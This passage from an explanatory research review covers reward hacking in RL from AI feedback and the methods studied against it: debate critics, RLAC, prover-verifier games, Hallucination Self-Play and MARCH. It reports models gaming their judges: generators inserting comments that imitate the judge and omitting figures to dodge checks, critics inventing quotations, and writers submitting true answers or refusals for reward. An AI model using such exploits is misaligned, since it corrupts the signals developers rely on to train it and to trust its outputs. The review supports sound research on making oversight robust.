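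Accuracy after the peak matters more, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak. The judge's verdicts also stayed accurate for much longer with the critic. Kenton and colleagues measured the verdicts' accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for random guesses, and falls with both false acceptances and false rejections.

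Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or an opponent. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator did not learn to insert such comments, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

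Debate also slowed the generator's learning, because the learning rate was a quarter of the usual one and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. It may therefore have taken longer to find exploits, which could explain part of the benefit. But when the researchers matched earlier and later versions of the two players, neither was clearly improving after about 40% of training, so debate probably did more than delay the same decline.

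A further experiment weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The judge's accuracy then held up best when the generator could reply to the critique, and worst when there was no critic. With the reply, the generator trained with the weakened judge was almost as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no reply.

Simpler changes did not work. When the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one, the generator learned to exploit the judge faster. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the decline steeper. Critics that did not train alongside the generator did no better than the judge alone.

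### When the critic misleads the judge

The critic gets more reward whenever the judge rejects the answer, even a correct one, so it can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the generator's accuracy collapsed in these runs.

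Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse, but may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters and quibbled over the wording of problems. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations. One version of its prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training the critic rarely did.

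Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some of this because they discard the critic after training and keep only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt. Their approach works only while the judge can tell a real fault from an invented one.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly. In a version with four turns, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers.

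The generator's accuracy still rose. This is possible because right answers receive more reward on average than wrong ones as long as the judge has a positive Youden's index. For example, a judge that passes 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones rejects most right answers but has an index of 0.2 (0.3 minus 0.1).

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
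|---|---|---|
| Generator and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave much to learn | Mostly within the model's ability already |
| Private reasoning | Long | At most 768 tokens |
| Length of a critique | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens, or about 550 words |
| Training runs | Three without a critic, four with one | One of each kind |

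Wells and colleagues blame the critic's constant incentive to attack and its advantage of speaking last. But the critic also spoke last in the main DeepMind experiment. The word limit is a more likely explanation, because the DeepMind critic took over in the same way without one. Nobody has tested this by changing only the limit. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising critiques that the generator can show are spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

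Whether a critic helps also depends on the judge it is paired with. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) held debates on programming tasks and visual puzzles, without any training. A critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and did not help in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of taking it on trust. Their post on the same work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds that the benefit came mostly from fewer false acceptances.

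It is unclear how much training the critic needs. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a judge choose the best of up to 20 answers to each of ten programming questions. Choosing from more answers raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding an unoptimised critic removed this effect, and optimising the critic brought no significant further gain. But best-of-20 sampling is mild optimisation compared with reinforcement learning, so a critic that works there may fail against a generator that keeps adapting, as DeepMind's untrained critics did.

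### Challenging the claim most likely to be wrong

A critic can do less harm if an outside verifier checks its criticism. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic reads a text and names one claim that is probably false. A first check confirms that the claim appears in the sentence the critic pointed to, so the critic can't earn a reward by inventing a claim. The verifier then checks only whether that claim is true. If it is false, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0, and if it is true, the rewards are reversed.

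This reward gives no credit for padding. Adding eight obvious truths to the draft biography of Clara Venning would raise its factual precision from 75% to 88%, but the draft would get no reward under RLAC if the critic identified the incorrect birth year. The method is also less sensitive to how an extractor splits the text. Wu and colleagues show how a single sentence about the singer Aaron Kwok can yield six overlapping claims that he is a singer or an actor, each counted separately in an average.

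They trained models to write eight-sentence biographies, with FActScore's Wikipedia check as the verifier. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B. "Every claim" is an earlier method that checks all the claims in each biography, and the reward model is a general one that predicts quality without checking facts.

| Training reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Factual precision | Checks in training |
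|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 439,000 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 77,000 |

RLAC checked four challenges per biography instead of about 30 claims, so it needed less than a fifth of the checks, and it reached slightly higher precision. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train and run the critic. In three repeated runs with the smaller Qwen3 4B, RLAC averaged 83.1% and checking every claim averaged 79.3%.

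The critic improved with training. In a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud, the untrained critic disputed that she was a prominent scholar based in the United States. The trained critic instead disputed that she had led a Friday prayer in a mosque, because that prayer took place in a church hall.

Training the critic also kept the generator from satisfying it by saying less. With a frozen critic, Qwen3 4B reached a precision of 82.5%, but its average number of supported claims fell from 19.6 to 17.8. When the critic trained alongside it, precision was 81.7% and supported claims rose to 21.6. The frozen critic gave slightly higher precision but a lower F1@20 (0.86 against 0.90, calculated from these averages).

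RLAC worked on other tasks when the researchers trained new models for them. On medical topics, it raised precision from 90.9% to 95.5%, while checking every claim gave 94.5%. On programming benchmarks, where the critic proposes a test that the program might fail, RLAC raised the average score from 55.1 to 56.6, while using an existing set of tests gave 55.9.

However, the method does not correct the verifier's errors. FActScore supplied both the reward and the final biography scores, and it passed almost half of the unsupported claims in the benchmark described earlier. The critic may learn to avoid unsupported claims that the verifier accepts, because it gets no reward for picking them. It could also learn to pick true but poorly documented claims that the verifier wrongly rejects. An independent reference verifier could test for both problems, but the published scores do not include one.

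The critic can't challenge an omission either. A shorter text gives it fewer claims to challenge, so the instruction to write eight sentences probably did much to preserve detail.

### Training the verifier on new falsehoods

Another approach is to improve the verifier's judgement by training it on text designed to fool it. An early large-scale example is *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024), which used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A large "prover" model earned reward for solutions that convinced a smaller verifier. These had to be correct when the prover was in its helpful role and wrong when it was in its sneaky role. The verifier then trained on solutions from all previous rounds, and the cycle repeated.

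The verifier became harder to fool. As training went on, people with limited time also judged the helpful solutions more accurately, and the sneaky ones less accurately. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be right, a loss called the legibility tax. The training required known answers to determine which solutions counted as sneaky.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, adapted the idea to claims about supplied documents. One copy of a model, the detector, learns to find statements that a document does not support. A second copy learns to write such statements. The detector examines each one ten times, and if it catches the hallucination in a share a of those attempts, the writer's reward is

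1 − a if a > 0, and 0 if a = 0

A hallucination that the detector catches once in ten attempts gets a reward of 0.9, while one it never catches gets no reward. The aim is to produce examples that are hard but still possible to learn from.

This second model also hacked its reward. It wrote true answers, which the detector rarely flags, and each one entered the detector's training data with the wrong label. Yang and colleagues therefore rewarded a response only if it lacked the known correct answer or named something absent from the question and documents. The model then turned to refusals and empty answers, which also lack the correct answer, so the researchers penalized those. In a hand-checked sample of ten responses, nine were real hallucinations, compared with none when the reward lacked these conditions.

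A comparison with a frozen writer tests whether the writer has to keep changing. The table gives the detector's average macro-F1 on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 tests.

| Source of hallucinations | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer that keeps training | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Frozen writer | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

One round with the frozen writer helped almost as much, but a second round made the detector much worse than before. A developer who repeatedly retrains a verifier on one old set of adversarial examples could run into the same problem.

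The improvement carried over to some new kinds of text. A 7-billion-parameter detector trained on questions and answers became better at checking summaries, and much better at checking descriptions of structured data. Averaged over three tasks, the share of hallucinated responses it missed fell from 37% to 28%, while false alarms rose slightly. But Yang and colleagues did not use the detector to reward a model that writes factual text, so we don't know how easily such a model would learn to fool it.

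### Hiding the answer from the checker

A more accurate verifier can still err if it reads a persuasive answer before checking it. Chain-of-Verification avoided this by answering its verification questions without the draft, and *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built the same separation into training. One model plays three roles. The solver answers a question from supplied documents, the proposer turns the answer's claims into questions, and the checker answers them from the documents without seeing the solver's answer.

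If the solver writes that Clara Venning was born in 1921, the proposer asks when she was born. The checker reads her obituary and answers 1923. The checker answers each question several times, and the majority answer counts. The reward is 0 if every claim matches the checker's answers and −1 if any claim differs. A vague claim may not pass so easily, since "the early 1920s" does not match "1923" if the comparison is strict.

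Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on either biomedical or general questions, without needing correct answers, and had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, judge the results. Across two benchmarks, the average share of answers consistent with the documents rose from 55% to about 75%. On a third, which includes financial and legal documents, it rose from 57% to 85% with biomedical training and 80% with general training. Biomedical training also raised accuracy from 19% to 36% on general questions that require facts from several documents. The gains carried over well between subjects, though all the tasks supplied the documents.

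The experiments do not show how much of this came from hiding the answer, because the main comparisons vary the reward and whether the checker also trains, but do not include a checker that can see the answer. Hiding the answer also can't remove errors that the solver and checker share. The same model plays both roles and reads the same documents in each, so it can misread a table the same way twice and earn the full reward.

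The number of questions also fell during training, which Li and colleagues recognise as possible reward hacking. Telling the proposer to write at least three questions kept the number higher, but it set no minimum for the information in the answer, and all three questions can concern easy facts. The system also concentrated on numbers, so a solver could avoid much of the checking by giving fewer figures.

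### What each method costs and covers

The methods differ as much in what they need as in how well they work.

| Method | Fault it addresses | Tested on | Main cost or requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate training | Fixed target, errors of judgement | Mathematics | Slower training and limits on the critic |
| RLAC | Fixed target | Biographies, medical texts, programs | A second model to train, but far fewer checks |
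| Prover-verifier games | Errors of judgement, fixed target | Mathematics | Known answers and some loss of accuracy |
| Hallucination Self-Play | Errors of judgement, fixed target | Answers, summaries and data descriptions | Repeated training of two models and safeguards for both |
| MARCH | Shared context | Answers from documents | Extra questions and several blind answers to each |

RLAC has the most direct evidence for long factual texts and is the only one of these methods that reduces the number of searches. The evidence for debate is stronger in one respect, because known answers showed exactly when the judge's verdicts diverged from the generator's accuracy. But a mathematical argument contains most of what the judge needs to test it, while a critic's claim that an obituary gives the year as 1923 is useful only if the judge can read the obituary. Kenton and colleagues expect judges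 to find persuasive but false arguments harder to recognise in subjects without such clear answers, and have not yet tested debate in such subjects.

Missing criteria remain a problem for all five methods. RLAC's critic challenges what the text contains, MARCH's questions come from the answer, and a debate critic's complaint about an omission matters only if the judge is instructed to consider omissions. A developer who wants detailed texts still has to reward detail or coverage separately.

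### When an exact check is worth its narrow scope

Checking against known answers gave the best accuracy in the DeepMind experiment because there was no judge to persuade. But the model then earned much higher reward on the training problems than on new ones, and the gap widened when it trained on only a fifth of the problems. With the language-model judge, the gap was small. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a trick that fools the judge works on almost any question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. An exact check therefore prevents false acceptances but needs a large and varied set of problems.

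A programmatic check also leaves out whatever it can't measure. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent, which should pass the tests without changing them and also write maintainable code. In factual writing, a program can confirm that a quotation appears in its source, that a figure matches a company filing or that a total adds up, but not that the quotation is fair or the figure relevant.

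A simple calculation shows when the narrow check is worthwhile. Let s be the share of all errors that an exact check covers, and c the share of errors that an ordinary verifier catches. If the exact check never fails within its scope, it catches s of the errors alone. Used together with the ordinary verifier, it catches

s + (1 − s)c

if the verifier catches the same share of the remaining errors.

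| Type of text | s | c | Exact check alone | Ordinary verifier alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of company accounts | 75% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 88% |
| Biography | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 55% |

These shares are invented, but the pattern is general. An exact check adds most when many errors are in figures, quotations or references. It can replace the ordinary verifier only if s is greater than c. Optimisation strengthens the case for an exact check, because c tends to fall as the generator learns the verifier's weaknesses.

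The generator can still avoid the check by leaving the figure out or giving only a rough one, so the reward also has to require the figures that readers need. A developer can list these in advance for company accounts, but the list for a biography would cover little more than a few dates, and most of the text would still depend on a verifier that can make mistakes.
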